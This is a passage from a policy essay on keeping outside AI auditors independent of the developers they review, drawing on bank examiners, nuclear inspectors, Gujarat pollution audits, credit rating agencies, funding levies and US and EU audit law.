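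Transluce's staff start the pilot in early December, so their six weeks end around the middle of January. They will probably be writing the report while Transluce and OpenAI settle the details of the larger assessment. This timing is awkward because Transluce will have the most to gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI just when the public most needs it to be frank.

### Who can end an arrangement?

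Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access Anthropic had promised as permanent. Amodei called it "ongoing", which sets no end date but does not rule one out. Gyges argues that METR is not independent, partly because Anthropic can end the arrangement, and adds that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

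Gyges is right about that power, since METR has access only with Anthropic's permission. The suspicion about motive is weaker, because Anthropic made its promise in public, and a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to risk the embarrassment of breaking it. The risk of embarrassment is METR's main protection, and it would shrink if the public lost interest or if Anthropic could point to another evaluator instead.

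OpenAI's published protocol has headings on scope, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, and publication, but none on early termination or renewal. The terms Transluce lists do not mention early termination either. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This is better than having no appeal, but the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

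In practice either company could stop the work within minutes, because it controls the laptops, the accounts and the building. It needs this ability in case an evaluator misuses access, for example by copying confidential material, and Charnock and colleagues recommend procedures for revoking access quickly when that happens. But a developer could use the same procedures to interrupt a test that was about to produce an embarrassing result. A contract cannot prevent this, but it can require the developer to explain the interruption and to pay a penalty if the explanation is inadequate.

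Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on how little access it gives. Mowshowitz approves of the four organisations and welcomes their work, but writes that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also notes the lack of standards for what evaluators may see and how they should report.

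A company that has never hosted outside assessors has a fair reason to limit their access at first, since it does not know which files they will need or what could leak. But an assessor who hopes for wider access later has a lot to lose by displeasing the company. OpenAI could still start cautiously if it wrote down now what would earn an assessor wider access, such as four months without a security breach, and stated that the assessor's findings will not affect the decision.

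### Informal help from staff

Auditors depend on the goodwill of individual employees as well as that of the company. An engineer may mention over lunch something no document records, such as that the team chose a probe's threshold after looking at the test data. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell onsite evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, but warn that staff may also censor themselves when evaluators are present.

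OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information they allegedly shared with METR. If they passed on trade secrets unrelated to safety, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, but if they were helping METR check a safety claim, the company punished the kind of help that makes an embedded evaluator useful. In either case, their former colleagues now have a reason to hesitate before talking to an assessor, so an auditor should not plan a review that depends on staff volunteering information.

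OpenAI's current rules make informal help even harder. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

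Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and from employees who are wrong. It also means an employee with a complaint must expect OpenAI to hear of it. Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim helps, but disclosing the refusal may identify the source if only two people could have known the fact.

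An auditor can protect such sources by treating a tip as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence. After hearing about the threshold, for instance, the auditor could ask for the complete history of changes to every probe in the review. The request would reveal little about who had talked, and the records would be stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. The agreement should also preserve employees' and evaluators' legal rights to report wrongdoing, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and prohibit the developer from punishing staff for answering an auditor's questions truthfully.

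### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Charnock and colleagues note that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500bn in assets. Like METR's staff, these examiners see how the business runs from day to day and can follow a problem until someone fixes it.

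However, federal law allows the examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, whereas METR cannot compel anyone at Anthropic to answer a question. A bank that dislikes an examiner's findings may complain to the agency, but it cannot cancel the examination.

Even with these powers, examiners inside banks have often been too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors had got wrong before the financial crisis. Beim reported that supervisors deferred to the banks, the culture valued consensus, and employees were afraid to speak up. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Because Beim relied on interviews, his report shows what insiders believed,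 but not how much the supervisors' deference contributed to the crisis.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists, among them Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused. The Fed denied that her findings played any part in her firing, and Goldman said that it did have policies on conflicts. A federal court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whether Goldman's policy was adequate.

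Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one recording, after a meeting about a deal, a colleague worried that criticism would discourage Goldman from disclosing such things. The Fed could have demanded the information, but its staff wanted Goldman to volunteer it. An examiner can demand a document only after learning that it exists, and so partly depends on the company's goodwill even when the law guarantees access. An interpretability auditor with a legal right to every probe would still rely on an engineer to say which of 40 versions the company used.

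The case also shows that pressure can come from an auditor's own employer. Segarra was dismissed by the New York Fed, which employed her to examine Goldman. If METR's directors worried about losing access to Anthropic, they could soften a frank report by their six embedded staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who are not embedded should periodically review the findings, in case embedded staff have grown too friendly with the developer. To guard against managers weakening the findings, the organisation should keep the embedded team's draft and record who changed each conclusion and why.

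### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. NRC rules require the operator to give inspectors who have met the security and safety requirements immediate, unfettered access, equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered similar employee-like access, but voluntarily.

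The NRC has also limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, because those who stay too long may lose their objectivity. Seven years is long enough to learn a complicated plant thoroughly. The operator has little to offer or withhold, because the inspector keeps a job at the NRC when the tour ends and can move to another plant, whereas an AI evaluator has far fewer places to move to.

A limit on each person's stay would therefore protect METR's independence less than it protects the NRC's. It would stop individual METR staff from becoming too close to Anthropic staff, but METR as an organisation would want access to the models as much as before.

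### Fixed terms and stated causes

A fixed term means that the developer cannot end access early because it dislikes a finding. The value of a fixed term depends on how many reports the auditor publishes before renewal comes up. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least one public report every quarter. At one per quarter, a three-year term would produce 12 reports. If renewal talks took up the last six months, only two reports would appear during the talks. In a six-week pilot, the only report would appear while renewal was being discussed. An auditor that expected no renewal would have the least to fear, but it would have to leave just as it had learned how the developer's systems work.

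A fixed term can also end before the work is finished. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They needed six days, and OpenAI agreed. An auditor should not have to ask for more time as a favour in the middle of an investigation. The agreement could let the auditor extend a review without permission by, say, half its planned length, as long as the auditor states what question remains open.

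Allowing the developer to end the agreement only for stated causes would protect auditors during the term. EU law similarly lets a company dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include disagreements over accounting treatment or audit procedures. An interpretability audit agreement could list a leak of confidential information, a serious breach of security rules or an undisclosed conflict of interest as grounds for termination, and expressly exclude an unfavourable finding or a dispute about a probe's threshold.

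A developer that wants to end an auditor's access can use a minor breach of its rules as a pretext, and almost any auditor will commit one over several months, for example by taking a notebook home. The agreement should therefore let the developer end access only for a serious breach and with written reasons. If one person is at fault, the developer should have to accept a replacement from the same organisation.

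Allowing termination only for stated causes does not stop a developer from waiting for the term to end and then declining to renew. US securities rules suggest a partial answer. A listed company that dismisses its auditor, or decides not to reappoint it, must announce this within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with its account, and file that letter publicly. AI developers could accept the same duties when they decide not to renew an auditor's contract. They would remain free to choose another auditor, but the old one would have a chance to say why it thought it had lost the work.

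### Outside arbitration

Someone other than the developer must decide whether a cause was good enough. A model may be out of date before an ordinary arbitration ends, but faster procedures exist. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator should normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. In UK construction disputes, an adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and both sides must comply unless a court or arbitrator later rules otherwise.

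Transluce's pilot lasts 42 days, so even a 15-day procedure would use up more than a third of it. The arbitrator could add the lost days to the end. For short pilots, it would be better to appoint someone in advance who already has clearance to see confidential material and can rule within two or three days. That person would need to understand interpretability well enough to tell whether an auditor needs activations from a particular layer. The small pool of experts is a problem here too, since many of them have ties to one side.

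An arbitrator's order might still not restore access, because a developer could prefer to pay damages. A right for the auditor to publish the ruling would probably deter the developer more than damages would.

### Access guaranteed by law

Some laws already require outside review, but that requirement does not protect any particular auditor from being replaced. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A developer that disliked one year's audit could presumably hire someone else the next year. In September 2026, developers also signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has the same gap, since Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

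The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and fine a developer that does not provide it. These experts depend on the Commission for future appointments, so they would lose little by annoying the developer. The Commission has no interpretability work of its own to defend, though it may have preferences about European companies.

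For interpretability, a law would have to specify that access includes activations, a probe's code and threshold, and the data used to test the probe. A developer could comply with a vaguer rule by letting the auditor send questions to the model and read its answers, which would not be enough to check a probe. Even under a specific rule, a developer that resented the law might supply only the listed items, without explaining them, so legal access would work best as a minimum that voluntary agreements can exceed.

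### Treating refusals as evidence

Until such laws exist, readers can respond to refusals themselves by drawing an adverse inference, which means taking an unjustified refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly.

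How far a refusal should change a reader's mind depends on how often developers with sound claims also refuse. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a probe works as the developer says. Developers refuse a certain test 40% of the time when the claim is false, and 10% of the time when it is true, because the test would expose real secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the claim is true is

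0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%.

If an arbitrator accepted most of the genuine reasons, so that only 2% of true claims led to an unjustified refusal, the chance that a claim was true after such a refusal would fall to about 17%. If developers refused equally often whether or not the claim was true, the chance would stay at 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters that someone checks the reasons. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason not to, and that they tell the evaluator the reason if they refuse.

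Adverse inference also discourages retaliation. If a developer dropped an auditor halfway through a review, readers would suspect the bad result it hoped to hide. This works only if outsiders know that the review began, so auditors should publish the start date, the planned end date and the claims under review before they see any results. Some agreements may include what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. Readers who see the dates but no report can then infer that the findings may have been unfavorable.

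Disclosing refused requests risks punishing the more open companies. A developer that admits auditors but refuses one request in ten could look worse than one that admits nobody and so has no refusals to disclose. Readers should therefore treat a claim that no outsider was allowed to test as unchecked, even if the developer has no refusals on record. Auditors can also abuse the rule by asking for far more than they need and publicising the refusals, so each request should name the claim it would help to test.

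Developers with real secrets to protect can often offer another test instead of refusing. For example, if a developer won't let its newest model's activations leave a secure system, the auditor could supply code that runs the probe inside that system and releases only the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The auditor would need to confirm that the developer ran the code unchanged on the right model. A developer that also refused this test would find it hard to justify the refusal on grounds of confidentiality.

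## Deciding who appoints and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with guaranteed access may owe its appointment to the developer it reviews. In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. This combines three tasks that different parties could handle: selecting the auditor, setting the fee and paying it.

Choosing the auditor gives a developer the most power. It can replace an auditor who reports that the developer's deception probe catches 73% of deceptive answers, or avoid hiring one it expects to be strict. Setting the fee lets the developer limit the work, because an auditor with money for only two weeks can't write many new test cases. Paying the fee matters less once someone else has chosen the auditor and set the amount, but a developer that pays late can still put pressure on a small auditor before the report is final.

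A developer can pay for all of an audit without controlling it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that the firm pays even when the authority appoints the reviewer. Drug companies likewise pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, but they can't go to another reviewer if the result disappoints them.

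The reverse can happen too. Donors rather than Anthropic pay for METR's work, but Anthropic still chose METR.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, but the factories chose them and negotiated the price, which averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

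Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 in the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
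- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

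To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

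The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Among plants in the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for interpretability, where few replacement auditors are available.

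Factories in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Some of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator seldom cut off a plant's electricity or threatened closure unless pollution was far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cutting pollution. Similarly, an honest report that a probe has failed may change little if nobody makes the developer act on it.

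### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment, because the new system simultaneously changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked at every plant in it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old one. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now thought a check could happen anywhere. A higher fee alone probably would not have worked, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

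The central pool also differed from an industry levy because factories in the new system did not pay for their audits. The researchers had raised the money for the study. The results show that auditors became more honest when factories lost control of them and someone checked their work. The study did not directly test a pool that factories must fund but can't control, though the source of the money probably wouldn't matter much if the factories had no say over who received it.

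Three differences make it harder to copy the system for interpretability. Interpretability findings depend more on judgement than a chimney reading does. There are also fewer interpretability auditors to choose from, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. And a pollution auditor needs about three days a year at each plant, while an interpretability auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies when they must learn a developer's code.

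Gujarat's regulator was persuaded by the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines required auditors to be assigned at random. J-PAL is the research network to which the study's authors belong.

### When rating agencies began charging issuers

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then made the same switch.

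In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

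The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up by a full category. This rise cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 prices. In the published paper, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) add that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest because they were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had just learned more about companies once they became clients, one might expect its ratings of other bonds to change too.

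We can't tell from the comparison which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, and the switch might have corrected that. Besides changing who paid, the switch also gave issuers some bargaining power over the agency. Still, it involved no back-checks or bonuses, so it is better evidence on the effect of who pays than the Gujarat experiment.

Investors who pay for ratings have conflicts of interest too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. A bank that has built its customer service on an AI model might similarly prefer not to hear that the model's deception probe is unreliable.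 If customers rather than developers paid for interpretability reviews, auditors would therefore face a different conflict of interest.

The think tank PPI defends charging issuers for credit ratings, arguing that despite the conflict of interest, this model gives a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings. Its evidence includes mortgage securities from the 2008 financial crisis, where those with better ratings still defaulted less often. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done while rating every one too high. An auditor could likewise rank two probes correctly and overstate the catch rate of both.

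### Why the US did not assign rating agencies

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. A new board would assign an agency to give each product its first rating, but the issuer would still pay for it.

The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required a study instead. Section 939F, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to introduce the Senate's system after the study unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better. The SEC's December 2012 report, as summarised by the law firm Orrick, covered an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other ways of paying rating agencies, and recommended a roundtable. According to Inside Mortgage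 Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), staff wanted more research before the SEC made a decision. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but did not create the board.

Opponents had argued that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. A board would also need to know which agencies were good. A board for credit ratings could eventually check ratings against defaults, but interpretability has no comparable record, so a board might reward auditors for polished reports or for agreeing with one another.

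These difficulties are real, but they don't show that assignment would have failed, since nobody tried it. The proposal was also easy to drop once Congress had let the SEC choose an alternative. If a law on AI audits leaves the method of appointment to a later study, assignment could be dropped again.

### Six options for AI

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The table compares six possibilities, several of which could work together.

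| Option | Who controls the auditor | New conflict | Can it buy interpretability skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns the auditor and the developer pays | The regulator | The auditor may want to please the regulator | Yes, if the fee is high enough and the regulator can recognise the skill |
| Industry levy | The administrator of the fund | Developers may lobby over the size of the levy and who runs the fund | Yes, and it could pay for training |
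| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about claims it would have to pay | Only if the findings help it to predict claims |
| Government auditors | A ministry or public agency | Politicians may want a national company to succeed | Yes, but public pay scales make it harder |
| Philanthropy | Donors, while the developer controls entry | Donors may hold shares or favour one answer | Yes, if donors give enough |
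| Licensed verification organisations | The licensing body, though the developer may choose among licence holders | Licence holders may compete to be lenient | Yes, if the licence tests for it |

**Regulator assignment** comes closest to what Gujarat adopted. A regulator with no interpretability staff might appoint a cybersecurity firm that can check password security but can't assess a probe's threshold. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an appointment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but not choose the replacement. Random selection also protects independence less when few organisations can do the review. Suppose there are only four, and one built the developer's tools while another employs its former head of interpretability. Excluding those leaves two, and the developer can try to stay on good terms with both.

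**Insurers** have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay anyone to examine it. An insurer that covers AI still has little financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $500m, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $500m or $50bn of damage. It might pay for tests of common failures that lead to lawsuits, but it has less reason to pay for a search for a rare hidden goal.

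**Government auditors** do not depend on any developer for their salaries. A public body can also hire people with the right skills, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done. Its staff found the faulty threshold in the published deception probe. Kalkar and colleagues warn, however, that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can weaken a government-run body. A government may also be a large customer of the developer it audits.

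**Philanthropy** can pay well and can start without legislation, but it leaves selection with the developer.

US states have taken up licensing more than any other option. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is an expert body licensed to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does not stop developers from shopping among the rest for a favourable one. False reports were common in the Gujarat study even though every auditor held a certificate from the regulator. A general licence is also little evidence that an auditor can review interpretability work. Kalkar and colleagues want each licence to cover a defined category of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in schools could not automatically assess cyber capabilities. The same rule could require a separate test for reviewing probes and features.

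One proposal would combine licensing with a fund that companies must pay into. An administrator independent of both companies and auditors would choose who does each review. Auditors would bid by submitting plans, and the administrator would reject technically inadequate ones before comparing prices. This should prevent the price competition that made proper pollution audits unprofitable in Gujarat. The administrator would pay the auditor when it completed agreed stages of the work, such as collecting the data and delivering the evidence, whatever the evidence showed.

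Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying auditors more for finding more failures. Such pay could bias auditors against developers as much as the current system may bias them in favour. A bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, avoids both problems in principle because it rewards agreement with a second measurement, whether the result is good or bad for the developer. In interpretability reviews, the bonus should apply only to figures such as the catch rate on a fixed set of answers. If it also covered judgements about what a feature means, auditors could earn it by guessing what the checker would say.

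### What a levy might cost

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, gives a rough idea of the scale of funding. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130m for six years, or about $21.7m a year.

If the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence split the cost of an audit fund of the same size equally, each would pay a levy of $3.6m a year. The fund would need 36 people to place six reviewers at each company, the number METR has at Anthropic. It would have about $600,000 a year per reviewer for pay, computing and administration, or $480,000 if it kept a fifth of its money for back-checks.

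That may be too little to attract experienced interpretability researchers away from developers. Doubling the levy to $7.2m per company would provide about $960,000 per reviewer after the same deduction. An equal split would also be crude, because the six companies include Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale based on the expected work, including how many model families a company has and how often it makes important changes.

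Under an equal levy, each company would provide 16.7% of the fund, slightly more than the 15% that some accounting rules allow from one client. The excess matters less than it would with an ordinary client if the law prevents a company from withdrawing its share. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects its fees this way, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action.

A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta can't take back what it put into the trust, but the Oversight Board relies on Meta to add more when the money runs low. An audit fund with the same design would be most independent just after a payment and least independent as the next one approached. Companies could reduce the problem by topping up the fund every year so that it always held enough for the next three years, which would give the auditors three years' notice if a company stopped paying.

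The fund would also need protection from its funders. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, independently of the funders and of each other. An AI audit fund could adopt the same structure before any law required it, with one committee choosing auditors and another checking the quality of their reports.

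### What the White House Accord requires

The voluntary Accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The article calls the Accord "morally binding" and says federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026) summarises its terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

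According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so a company may have to choose an auditor before it knows the standards the auditor will apply.

Under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality, for example if one hired a firm with no other ties to it and the other hired the firm that had designed the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers if the rules required accreditation. That is a reason to be careful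 about Desai's remedy, but the gap is still a problem.

The gap is wider for interpretability. A company could hire a competent auditor of its management procedures who confirms that staff run a deception probe before every release but never asks whether the probe works. Such an audit might satisfy the Accord's general aim of checking internal controls. Readers should check which specific claims the auditor tested before treating the report as evidence about the inside of a model.

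### State laws and federal proposals

US states have gone further than the Accord in some respects. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation up to October 2026.

| Measure | Must developers have an outside audit? | What it requires of the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | It must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies |
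| California SB 813 | No | To gain official status as an IVO, it must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | No | It must join a state register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, the state is running a voluntary pilot | The state may approve up to five expert-led IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | No | To get a licence, it must be independent of the AI industry and use rigorous methods |
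| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | It must hold a licence through the Department of Commerce |

Illinois has the strongest requirement in force, but its effect depends on what "financially independent" means. Developers will hire the auditors, so the phrase presumably allows an audit fee. It might bar auditors from holding shares in a developer or having large consulting contracts with one. A very strict reading would exclude any auditor that earns most of its income from frontier companies, which would favour organisations funded by donations. Whoever enforces the law will need to decide whether free computing time counts as a financial tie, and whether a firm that hopes to sell itself to a developer is independent of it.

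Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency decides which organisations may call themselves independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to use one. The official status may still be useful if customers, courts or insurers come to expect it. Connecticut rewards developers more directly by letting companies that pass a review use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer an IVO that is likely to pass them.

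The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a subtitle on independent verification. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require audits twice a year by federally licensed IVOs and protect the IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed willful misconduct. This immunity might encourage auditors to publish bad news by reducing their fear that the developer will sue. But it would also remove one of the main deterrents to leniency, because people harmed by a careless audit could not sue the auditor. Protecting auditors only from claims by the developer they audit would keep the benefit without removing that deterrent.

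### Existing definitions of independence

Legislators could borrow a definition of auditor independence from New York City, which requires a yearly bias audit of the automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Its rules disqualify an auditor who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

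The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

Both sets of rules would settle cases that the Accord appears to leave open, though neither was written for interpretability. Under New York City's test, a company that had built a developer's deception probe could not audit that probe. The EU's test would stop an auditor from selling the developer a monitoring platform soon after a favourable review. In both systems, however, the audited company chooses its auditor.

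### Giving up control without a law

A developer that must hire an auditor by the Accord's deadline could give up much of this control in the contract. It could ask an outside body, such as a university or a professional association, to list qualified organisations and choose one at random. That body would also estimate the work and set the fee. The developer would put the full fee in an account it could not withdraw from, and the outside body would release the money as the auditor finished each stage.

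The developer would still choose the body that appoints the auditor, and could replace that body after an unwelcome appointment. Several developers could make this harder by jointly appointing one body for a fixed term, with a rule that no company could remove it alone. They would have to agree on what counts as a qualified interpretability auditor, which might take longer than the weeks left before the deadline. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on a short contract for the first review and letting the joint body appoint the next one.

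## Deciding how long an auditor may stay

Even if an outside body appoints the auditor, the auditor and the developer's staff can grow close as they work together. Rotation rules limit how long they do so by requiring either a new audit firm or only a new lead auditor. A new firm brings its own methods and has no earlier reports on that client to defend. A new lead within the same firm inherits the team and its files, and the firm still hopes to keep the client. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems that draws lessons for AI, includes rotation, selection and pay among the features that affect an auditor's independence.

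### The limits in US and EU law

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (reprinted by McGraw Hill) limits how long individual partners may work on a listed company's audit. A firm may not audit the company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on that company's audit in each of the five previous fiscal years. The firm can stay indefinitely if it changes those partners. The SEC (2003) added a seven-year limit for certain other partners on the team. Article 17 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014 limits how long both partners and firms may stay. The CEAOB, a committee of EU audit regulators, says the article is meant to address the familiarity threat, which is the risk that a long relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic to the client.

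| Rule | Who must leave | Longest stay | Gap before returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203 and SEC rules | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| SEC rules | Certain other partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | The audit firm | 10 years | 4 years |

EU countries can shorten or extend the ten-year limit. They may extend it to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after ten, and the existing firm can win that tender. They may extend it to 24 if the company instead appoints at least two firms that sign a joint report. A regulator can then add up to two more years in exceptional cases, so a firm could in principle stay for 26. However, a firm can't restart the count by merging with another, and other members of its network in the EU can't take over the audit during the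 four-year gap.

### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

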